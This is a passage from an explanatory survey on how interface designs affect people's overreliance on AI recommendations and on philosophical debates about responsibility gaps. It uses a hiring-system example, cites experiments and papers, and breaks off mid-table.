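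Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions worked best. People who answered it missed fewer errors than those who answered the what-if question, but no version differed significantly from having no questions. The difference may exist only because the what-if question distracted people. A further analysis, adjusted for differences between participants, ranked the four groups in the opposite order. It also reversed which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have coded the results backwards.

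### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical approach is to withhold the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, which lets the operator choose a possible answer and then shows her the evidence for and against it. The recruiter could ask for the evidence in favor of inviting an applicant and the evidence in favor of rejecting him. This is meant to stop her from settling on the system's answer before she has considered the alternatives.

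Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a fact x and a possible answer h, it is

weight = log [ P(x given h) / P(x given not h) ]

Suppose that 40% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones have a certain certificate. Suitable applicants are four times as likely to have it, so its weight is log 4, or about +1.4. If 20% of suitable applicants and 30% of unsuitable ones have an employment gap, a gap has a weight of about −0.4. For an applicant with both, the weights add up to about +1.0 if the two facts are independent within each group. If half of all applicants are suitable, this one has about a 73% chance of being suitable.

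With only two options, the weights effectively reveal the recommendation, because a positive total favours "interview" and a negative one favours "reject". Withholding the recommendation matters more when there are several options and the operator can see that two have similar support.

Le and colleagues tested the design on 302 people, who judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. The study was set up so that the model was wrong about six of the twelve houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges.

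| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the prediction only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Showing people evidence for every option produced one of the better results for any design. It cut overreliance by 21 percentage points while reducing agreement with correct predictions by only 7, and it took no extra time. People's estimates of how likely each price was also became slightly more accurate.

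But testing the design with a system that is wrong half the time favors caution. A company with a more accurate system would lose more from the 7-point change and gain less from the 21-point change. If people behaved the same way, the design would raise accuracy only for systems that are right less than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong price range then found the right one.

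Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. For one expensive house, the evidence for "medium" was entirely positive, and the evidence against "high" was strong. In a smaller follow-up group, everyone who saw the evidence for every option wrongly chose "medium" because they compared the options, as the design intended.

In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI's output was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including one with no AI.

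However, the recommendations changed how much evidence people required. Benk and Miller measured this with a method that separates the ability to tell cases apart from the willingness to say "yes". If H is how often someone detects a theme that is present and F is how often they report one that is absent, their threshold is

c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

where Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A value of zero means that they miss themes as often as they report false ones, and a positive value means that they are reluctant to say "yes". Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference.

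Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. A forensic analyst who needs less evidence to declare a match may accuse more innocent people, even if her accuracy stays the same. But participants without AI were already very reluctant to say "yes", with a threshold of about 1.2, and the recommendations moved that threshold closer to zero. Whether that was harmful depends on which kind of mistake is worse, which the experiment couldn't settle.

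### Partial, contrastive and step-by-step explanations

Some designs leave part of the reasoning to the operator, to encourage her to think harder. In the house-price experiment, for example, one group saw evidence without the prediction. They agreed with wrong predictions about as rarely as people who saw evidence for every option, but they disagreed with 41% of the right predictions. Many had trouble telling what the evidence supported, so they ignored it and judged the house for themselves.

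Showing part of a solution seems to have a smaller drawback. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation. Complete solutions worked even better. This makes sense if people use the solution to check the answer, as in the maze experiments, because the missing part may contain the mistake.

A *contrastive* explanation states why the system chose one answer rather than a particular alternative. The recruiter may want to know why an applicant ranked below someone she considers weaker, instead of seeing a list of everything that affected his score. A contrastive explanation can answer that question directly, and she may then notice that the comparison is unfair. Contrastive explanations are commonly thought to suit the way people think, but Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that studies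 of them have produced inconsistent findings.

Another design divides a decision into steps and lets the operator accept or correct the AI's work at each one. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people checked factual claims in this way. This helped when the AI's advice was misleading, but it depended on people judging the intermediate steps well. A recruiter might similarly check whether the system has read the CV correctly before she considers its ranking. She could correct a misread job title even if she could not check the final prediction.

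### Showing uncertainty and inconsistency

A system can also show how likely its recommendation is to be right. Suppose the recruiter's system is right about 90 of 100 applicants and its confidence scores are accurate. Its confidence is 95% for 80 applicants and 70% for the other 20, so it makes four errors in the first group and six in the second. If the recruiter reviews only the 20 less certain cases and always reaches the right answer, she finds six of the ten errors.

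As with odd explanations, she should check these cases rather than reject the advice, since rejecting all 20 recommendations would correct six errors and introduce 14. Low confidence means the system may be wrong, but a 70% chance of being right may still be better than her own. To use the score properly, she also needs to know how good her own judgement is.

Displays of the AI's confidence have had little effect. Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that showed the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The effect depended on how the AI expressed its doubt.

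*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested three designs that estimate how likely the person is to be right, as well as how likely the AI is. One displayed both estimates, one used them to adapt the order of the decision process, and one used them to adapt the AI's recommendation. All three helped people rely on the AI more appropriately, mainly by reducing unwarranted trust, and joint performance improved. The researchers found no increase in unwarranted distrust, which is unusual among these designs.

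Agreement could still make people too confident. One participant who saw both estimates said they felt "very confident on those that we all agreed on". A company would also need to estimate each recruiter's accuracy well, which is hard when nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

There is less evidence that showing people an AI's inconsistencies helps them catch errors. In the used-car experiment, visible disagreement between the AI's two verdicts made little difference, though the disagreement wasn't a sign of error there. In the factual-question experiment, people usually accepted the self-contradictory answers. A system could point out such contradictions itself so that people don't have to find them.

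### Feedback and known weaknesses

Feedback on past decisions could teach operators which recommendations to doubt. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues gave this idea tentative support, but a review they cite found outcome feedback in only six of 124 studies. They call for more experiments that vary the presence and type of feedback, and cite *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) as an example.

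Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that had published results for individual cases. People learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Learning to follow a better AI would improve accuracy, but it is different from learning to catch the AI's errors.

In the word-theme experiment, everyone first judged ten cases with feedback and then ten without. All groups became better at telling real themes from false ones, and the group that explored evidence without a recommendation improved most. People who saw recommendations also began to accept weaker evidence. These results suggest that people may learn different habits from different displays. Because everyone got the same feedback, the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

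A company can tell operators about the AI's weaknesses before they discover these themselves. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues (2025) in which explaining the AI's weaknesses improved joint performance on a dynamic control task, where people keep adjusting a system as conditions change.

For the recruiter, a warning could work much like an accurate confidence score. Suppose that 20 of her 100 applicants have employment gaps, and the system makes six of its ten errors on them. If someone warns her about this, she knows which files to review even when every explanation looks normal. The warning doesn't depend on a faithful explanation of each case, and she doesn't have to learn the pattern from her own mistakes.

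But somebody has to find the weakness first, which requires cases with known outcomes. Operators may also apply a warning too broadly. If the recruiter rejected the advice for all 20 applicants with gaps, she would correct six errors but again introduce 14.

### A second AI that argues back

When operators can't find errors themselves, a second AI could look for them. It might be a critic that lists problems with the recommendation, or an opponent that argues for the other answer. In a debate, the two systems also respond to each other. Designers hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than finding the right answer, and that a person can recognise a flaw once the AI has pointed it out.

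The scoring formula shows what a debate would have to achieve. Suppose that one AI defends the recommendation, another attacks it, and the recruiter accepts whichever argument she finds more convincing. Let *q* be how often the side that is right convinces her. If this doesn't depend on which side made the original recommendation, she follows right advice and rejects wrong advice equally often, so

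joint accuracy = q

If the system is right 90% of the time and the correct side of a debate convinces the decision-maker 80% of the time, she catches eight of the system's ten errors per 100 applicants. She also rejects 18 of its 90 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Debating every recommendation would improve accuracy only if people could judge debates more reliably than the system makes recommendations. If the system were right 60% of the time, the same debates would raise accuracy to 80%.

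Whether these designs catch more errors depends on whether right answers are easier to defend than wrong ones. They weren't in the factual-question experiment by Kim and colleagues, though people there saw only one argument at a time, and direct comparison might have helped. If two arguments seem equally good and the operator can't check either, the operator will side with the more persuasive writer, even if that writer is wrong. The example of the expensive house shows that even comparing evidence can lead everyone to the wrong answer.

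A critic is more promising if its objections point to something the operator can check. In hiring, it could quote a line of the applicant's CV that contradicts the recommendation, rather than say only that the applicant "shows promise". The recruiter can then read the line herself and doesn't have to judge which AI argues better.

The second AI must also make different mistakes from the first. If both learned from the same biased hiring decisions, the recruiter might never hear an objection. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines a related danger, that people feel pressure to conform when they have several AI advisers.

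A company could hold fewer debates by starting one only when the first system is uncertain or the recruiter disagrees. In the example with the two confidence levels, the system gets 70% of the uncertain cases right. If the correct side wins 80% of the debates about those cases, accuracy on them rises to 80%, and the recruiter can leave the other 80 recommendations alone.

### Comparing the designs

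The table compares the tested designs by how often people rejected wrong advice. In the meal and house-price experiments, people had more than two options, so those who rejected wrong advice sometimes chose another wrong answer.

| Design | Failure it targets | Wrong advice rejected | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or requesting advice | Accepting advice without thinking | 36% → 52% | Greater complexity, probably some lost right advice | Mixed, with later failures |
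| Questions about the AI's plan | Overlooking its assumptions | No significant change | An extra step every time | One experiment |
| Explanation without the recommendation | Reading only the verdict | 26% → 46% | Right advice rejected: 18% → 41% | One experiment |
| Evidence for every option | Fixing on one answer | 26% → 47% | Right advice rejected: 18% → 24%; sometimes slower | Promising but mixed |
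| AI confidence | Treating all advice alike | No significant change | Little | Mostly no effect |
| Estimates for both human and AI | Misjudging who is more likely to be right | Improved | Requires data on the operator | One promising experiment |
| Feedback or warnings about weaknesses | Not knowing where the AI fails | Unclear | Requires known outcomes | Tentative |

Showing evidence for every option has the best measured trade-off, but it suits decisions where the AI is often wrong and several answers are plausible. If the system is very accurate, a company would probably do better to direct operators' attention to a few suspicious cases than to make them doubt every recommendation.

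Users may not choose the designs that help them most. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found that people rated the combination of both questions most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance. One participant they interviewed complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

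These reactions matter more at work than in an experiment. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested such designs in single sessions. A recruiter who has to answer the same question about every applicant may soon answer it without thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing increased people's bias towards the AI's advice, and links the problem to doctors who tire of constant alerts.

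## What a responsibility gap is and whether it exists

None of these designs catches every error. Some wrong advice will get through, and then the question is who is responsible for the result.

Suppose the recruiter's system lowers the score of anyone who has taken parental leave. It learned to do this from the company's past decisions, and it shows the recruiter only each applicant's rank and score. She rejects a good applicant on its advice. The developers didn't know about the pattern, the company never asked for it and the recruiter couldn't see it. The applicant seems to have a fair complaint, but it is hard to say against whom.

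### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, he writes, the operating manual determines who is responsible for a machine, because users can learn from it what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone uses a candle in the ordinary way and burns down her house, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

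Machines that learn while in use don't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic by trial and error. One lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a business meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The error wasn't a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

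An accident for which nobody is responsible creates a responsibility gap only if that seems wrong. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. This isn't a gap, because that outcome doesn't seem wrong.

With some assumptions that later writers often make explicit, the argument is:

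1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts (the *knowledge condition*) and had enough control over what happened (the *control condition*).
2. The people who make and use a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm it does.
5. Some of these harms call for someone to be responsible.
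6. Therefore, there is a responsibility gap.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so a critic has to reject premise 1, 2, 3 or 5. Most philosophers accept premise 3, although *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) challenges it. Premises 1, 2 and 5 are more controversial.

Matthias was writing mainly about machines that act without human approval. He did consider having an expert check every output of a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, but he dismissed the idea because the system was meant for remote areas with no expert. More generally, he thought that people can't supervise a machine that has information they lack or that works too fast for them.

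The recruiter is in a better position because she has the applicant's file and can reject any recommendation, so she seems to meet the control condition. It is less clear that she meets the knowledge condition, because she doesn't know that she is rejecting someone for having taken parental leave. The obvious way to give her that knowledge is to explain the recommendation, and Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) defend a version of this proposal.

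### Blame, answers and compensation

People who disagree about responsibility gaps often have different kinds of responsibility in mind. *Blameworthiness* means that someone did wrong without an adequate excuse, so resentment or punishment would be fair. *Answerability* usually means being able to explain and justify a decision to others. *Legal liability* is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes it harder to see which kind is missing.

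A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes a decision-maker who can't justify a decision because she relied on an opaque system, but still deserves blame for that carelessness. Conversely, a recruiter might have good reasons for a decision that turns out badly, and be able to give them, without deserving any blame.

Under strict liability, a court can make a company pay compensation even if nobody there intended harm or was careless. The rejected applicant might then receive money, but this wouldn't show that anyone had done wrong, and he might still not know why the company rejected him.

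### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. They call it the culpability gap. All four can arise with AI advice:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A recruiter rejects an applicant because of a hidden penalty for parental leave that nobody could have foreseen |
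| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | A doctor accepts a system's diagnosis but can't tell the patient the reasons for it |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the decision to the public | A benefits office refuses claims on the advice of a contractor's system, and the contractor won't disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and carry out their duty to prevent harm | Managers buy a hiring system to save time and never think of checking whom it rejects |

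The benefits example resembles real cases. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors that were unable or unwilling to explain failures in the welfare systems of some US states. In a traditional office, the official who met the claimant had considerable freedom to decide the case. Digital systems move much of that freedom to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

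An active responsibility gap can arise because people have a duty but don't realise it, or because they know about it but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. If the managers should have checked whom their system was rejecting, they may deserve blame for not checking, in which case there is no culpability gap. Whether anyone is to blame for a harm therefore often depends on what people should have done long before it happened.

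### Why a human decision-maker doesn't settle the matter

A company may hope to avoid these gaps by making a person decide each case. According to Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, this person must know enough about how the system works to understand its advice, and must be able to consider the moral and legal aspects of each decision without time pressure. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent half a minute or less on each application, which left little time for this. Buddeberg adds that if nobody understands why a system reached a conclusion, the person in the loop can at best explain why people use the system.

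The person who decides is also only one of many people who contributed to the result. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates it with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had made the ship unstable and left out useful warning lights.

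The chapter distinguishes the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap. Several people were responsible for the ferry disaster, and it was hard to work out who was responsible for what, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, however, regard many hands as an old source of culpability gaps, which AI makes worse.

Both views can be right, depending on whether the people involved were at fault. If the developers of the hiring system skipped an important test and the recruiter hardly looked at the file, they each deserve some blame. But if the developers ran every test that experts recommended, the company relied on the results and the recruiter read the file carefully, their reasonable actions could still combine to produce an unfair rejection.

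### Whether the decision is the recruiter's own

Zeiser raises a different problem, which can arise even when nothing goes wrong. A decision normally reflects the values of the person who makes it, as when a lenient judge gives a lenient sentence. Philosophers call responsibility in this sense *attributability*, and it concerns whose decision it was rather than who deserves blame for it.

His example is also a recruiter, Susan, who wants a balance of men and women and a diverse staff, but sometimes gives priority to team spirit or specialist skills. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. If she reads all the applications herself, her choice expresses these values. If she follows an AI system without knowing how it weighs, for example, experience against education, her choice partly expresses values she has never considered.

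Zeiser calls this an *attributability gap*. It occurs when a tool's values strongly influence a decision but the decision-maker hasn't endorsed them as her own. Susan needs to know what the system's values are, even if they happen to match hers. Otherwise the decision may not be hers, even if she makes the final choice and picks the best applicant. Crompton (2021), in *The decision-point-dilemma*, similarly notes that decision support can greatly influence the people who use it.

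Zeiser discusses several remedies. A system could show Susan its values so that she can decide whether to endorse them, or it could let her change them. It could also leave the value judgements to her and supply only descriptive information, but Zeiser argues that even this can make a decision less her own.

This problem may not be entirely unique to AI. Recruiters also follow company policies they didn't write and might not agree with. They choose on behalf of an employer, so perhaps the decision should express the employer's values rather than theirs. But a recruiter can read a policy and question her manager about it. If a system's values come from patterns in old hiring decisions, there may be nobody who chose them and can defend them.

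### People who took the risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the control condition in premise 1. Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but most people would hold her responsible because she chose to drive knowing that she might have one. This is *indirect responsibility*, meaning responsibility for an earlier fault that led to the harm. By the same reasoning, a person who decides to use an AI system is responsible for the kinds of harm she knew, or should have known, it might cause.

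The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion by disputing premise 2. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, summarise his argument about a military commander who uses an autonomous weapon. The commander may have no control over a particular death, but she controls the risk of such deaths because she can decide not to use the weapon.

Matthias anticipated part of this argument. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but called that "a different point" from responsibility for what a particular lift did. He also thought that statistical knowledge doesn't help, because a manufacturer that knows 97% of its lifts run almost perfectly still can't predict which lift will fail or when. The main question is therefore whether responsibility requires being able to foresee the particular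 case or only the kind of harm.

Foreseeing the kind of harm often seems to be enough for ordinary blame, as the epilepsy case shows. Discrimination is a well-known risk of hiring systems, so a company that uses one without checking for it can hardly call the result unforeseeable. But if two companies take the same precautions and only one is unlucky, it isn't obvious that the unlucky one deserves more blame, since both took the same risk. If the precautions were reasonable, perhaps neither deserves any. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

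### Too much responsibility rather than too little

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects premise 1 more completely. He thinks a person can be responsible for a harm even if she did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to walk away as though the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the child's family an answer, even if he can say only that he took every care.

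Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. A person has it if she caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. He supports the idea with an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone has a reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't go, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. Similarly, Kiener argues, someone who has failed to prevent a harm should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the victims.

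Many people can meet this condition when an AI system causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day, the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks that Carol and Dan must both answer for it, along with any testers, designers and regulators who contributed. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, but sharing the duty does not release anyone from it.

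On this view, AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Kiener acknowledges that this creates a new dilemma, because it is impractical to demand answers from everyone but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

Gap theorists can reply that nobody in these examples deserves blame, so a culpability gap remains. Kiener answers that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing. If people reliably answered to one another for the harm they caused, he doesn't see why anyone would also need blame, unless their answers showed that somebody was at fault.

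The applicant's case shows a weakness in this reply. He wants to know why the company rejected him. On Kiener's account, the recruiter owes him an answer, but she can only say that the system ranked him 71st and that she saw no reason to doubt it. Kiener would accept this answer, because he doesn't think answerability requires a detailed explanation. But Zeiser, like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, is concerned with whether anyone can explain the decision properly, and perhaps nobody can, even if many people owe the applicant an answer.

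### Whether practice comes first

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. Premise 1 assumes that a person's knowledge and control determine whether she is responsible, and that blaming her is fair only if she had enough of both. As Oimann and Tollon interpret him, Tigard follows the philosopher Peter Strawson in reversing this order: people are responsible because others hold them responsible, for example by resenting what they did or asking them to justify it. On this view, these practices take many forms and can adapt to new technology, so AI may complicate them without creating a gap.

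Oimann and Tollon found no author who both holds this view of responsibility and believes in the gap. Much of the dispute is therefore about responsibility itself rather than AI. They also discuss the standard objection that practices can be mistaken. For example, small children wouldn't become responsible if most people began to blame them as they blame adults.

Defenders of the view usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting. But it is hard to say when resenting the recruiter would be fitting without asking what she knew and what she could have done, which are the questions Matthias started with. Tigard's view allows for more demands that don't involve blame, such as asking for reasons, but it doesn't obviously show that there is always someone to blame.

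### Whether a gap would matter

Other critics dispute premise 5. They accept that perhaps nobody is responsible for some harms, but doubt that this is a serious problem. Kiener mentions Königs as an example, and agrees that few writers have explained exactly what would be wrong with a gap.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe this view, such accidents are acceptable if the technology reduces the overall risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and engineers have made failures as rare as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that AI, unlike bridges, doesn't yet have an agreed standard of reasonable care, and they don't want engineers to set that standard alone. A company may also be unable to know whether its system treats people unfairly.

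*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that two purposes of holding people responsible can often be achieved in other ways. One is to prevent the harm from happening again. If a hiring system ignores women's applications, a programmer may be able to correct it without anyone being punished. The other is to show that the victim matters. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier and nobody is responsible, a funeral can still affirm the value of his life.

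The argument about prevention depends on somebody noticing the fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to be careful. This is especially worrying in hiring, where mistaken rejections are hard to detect. But this worry may only show that someone should be assigned to look for errors. It doesn't follow that someone must be to blame for errors that nobody could have found.

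Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and whoever chooses has to live with that. For example, a doctor may have one free bed and two patients who need it. Leaving the choice to a machine could relieve people of this burden. Danaher (2016) had earlier worried about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one is suitable to punish.

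His suggestion doesn't fit AI advice very well. If a system only recommends a patient, the doctor still has to choose, and she may feel the burden as strongly as before. She could escape it by always accepting the recommendation, but then she would no longer be a check on the system. Many decisions also aren't tragic. Rejecting a good applicant because he took parental leave is unfair, and nobody gains anything important from it.

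### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers think that organisations can prevent many gaps by designing the whole arrangement of people and machines differently. Their goal is *meaningful human control*. In the version that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018, it has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the arrangement as a whole responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
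- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and can't do, and is aware that others may rightly hold her responsible for it and able to act accordingly.

Tracking doesn't require the software to understand moral reasons, because people can do that. For instance, if a company wants to treat parents fairly, its hiring process must change when someone shows that it disadvantages them. An applicant's appeal to a human reviewer could be enough, but only if the reviewer can overturn the decision.

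Tracking also widens the search for responsible people. In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. The legal case focused on the safety driver, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that others deserve some blame too. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the Arizona authorities had allowed it to attract technology companies.

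Tracing is meant to prevent both scapegoating and impunity. It would be unfair to blame a safety driver who was never trained to take over in time. But there is also a problem if the managers know about the dangers and don't care, while the drivers care but lack the skill to prevent an accident, because all the conditions of responsibility are then met within the organisation, but not by any one person.

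Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think explainable AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps. An explanation may come too late, or only specialists may understand it. It also doesn't give anyone the authority or motivation to act on it. A person can also be responsible without an explanation. A manager who uses a system knowing that nobody can predict or explain its behaviour can be to blame for the harm it does.

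For the hiring system, meaningful human control would therefore require more than a better display. Somebody would have to test the system for unfair patterns, and the company would have to tell the recruiter about the system's weaknesses. She would need enough time to read the files and the freedom to reject the advice without getting into trouble. The managers would have to know that they are responsible for these arrangements and be willing to stop using the system if it can't meet the company's standards.

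This list is demanding, and the two conditions leave important choices open. Zeiser points out that tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count. A system might respond to sound general moral reasons, or to the company's reasons, without reflecting the recruiter's own values. Tracing also requires only one suitable person, who might be a manager. It could then be fair to hold the manager responsible for the applicant's rejection, even though the recruiter who made the decision didn't understand it.

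## The argument that explanations make the human decision-maker responsible

A company could satisfy the tracing condition with one well-informed manager. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue for a stricter requirement, that in many important cases the person who makes the decision should herself be responsible for it. They argue that she often can't be unless the system explains its recommendation. By "responsible" they mean that it would be fitting to blame her for a wrong decision or praise her for a good one.

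In the main example, a human resources manager called Herbert is filling a management position, and April, a Black woman, applies. If Herbert rejects April because of her race and gender, he is clearly to blame. If software instead screens the applicants without human involvement and ranks April last for the same reason, she has suffered much the same wrong, but nobody decided to reject her.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible. One is that people who may face blame have an incentive to be careful. The other is justice. They compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who can't reasonably blame anyone. People built and used the system that harmed April, so it seems she should be able to demand an apology or amends from somebody.

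### Why the developers may not be to blame

The developers or the managers who bought the system might be indirectly responsible for a biased rejection. Baum and colleagues accept this for people who were careless, but they think this answer often fails, because many people contributed to the system and all of them may have taken proper care. Developers often can't test for bias against a group because their data doesn't record who belongs to it.

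Bias can also hide in the statistics. Suppose a company checks how often its system rejects qualified applicants:

| Qualified applicants | Women rejected | Men rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| **White** | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| **Total** | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The system rejects 20% of women and 20% of men, and 20% of Black and 20% of white applicants. But it rejects Black women three times as often as white women. The company could find this by comparing combinations of race and gender. If it also included age, disability and social class, many of the groups would be too small to compare.

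Even a known bias may not make anyone blameworthy. The least biased system anyone could build might still treat a few people unfairly while being much better overall than human recruiters. In that case, a company seems to have done nothing wrong by using it.

Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should often make the final decision. They allow exceptions for trivial choices, such as film recommendations, and for some decisions that leave no time for a person to step in. For instance, if self-driving cars were clearly safer than human drivers, it might be right to use them and accept the responsibility gap.

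### What Herbert knows he is doing

Suppose the system only advises Herbert. Its hidden bias leads it to recommend rejecting April, but it doesn't give him a reason. Since the system is accredited, he reasonably believes it has no such bias, and he follows the recommendation.

Herbert meets the knowledge condition for one description of his action but not for another. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. Flipping the switch and electrocuting the neighbour are the same action, but she could only have known that she was flipping the switch, so she isn't directly responsible for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her, so she still has nobody to blame for the discrimination.

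If an explanation shows that April's race and gender lowered her score, Herbert can know that following the advice would be discriminatory. The system might instead have used factors that correlate with race, such as her university, hobbies and postcode. These look innocent or irrelevant, but Herbert may realise that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He can then check how the system rated applicants with otherwise similar files.

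| What Herbert sees | What he can know about following the advice |
|---|---|
| Only the recommendation | It means rejecting April |
| April's race and gender lowered her score | It means discriminating against her |
| Her university, hobbies and postcode lowered her score | It may mean discriminating against her |

In the last case, Herbert has reason to suspect discrimination but can't be certain of it. If he rejects April without checking, it seems fair to blame him for taking the risk, though perhaps not as much as if he had knowingly discriminated. Baum and colleagues also concede that he may not be responsible if he doesn't know that software can discriminate in this way. Someone else may then be at fault for not preparing him for the job.

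### The dilemma of unexplained advice

Baum and colleagues have a second argument, which works even if the system isn't biased. Suppose Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April among his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, has great grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three and doesn't explain why.

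Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. The system may have made a mistake, or it may have noticed something he missed, such as a tendency for people with this combination of strengths to leave quickly for better jobs. He can't tell which, because he can't compare its reasons with his own. Baum and colleagues argue that his choice is therefore arbitrary, whether he keeps April or drops her. He doesn't know whether dropping her would wrong her or keeping her would harm the company, so he isn't directly responsible for his decision.

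Such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because they are the cases in which advice could improve a decision. Companies that use unexplained advice therefore face a dilemma. The advice is pointless if the system agrees with Herbert or if his own reasons are conclusive. If the system disagrees and his reasons are inconclusive, its advice undermines the responsibility he was there to bear.

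Could Herbert settle the disagreement by looking at who has been right more often? Suppose that he judges 70% of applicants correctly, the system judges 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. For 1,000 applicants, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Herbert right** | 560 | 140 |
| **Herbert wrong** | 240 | 60 |

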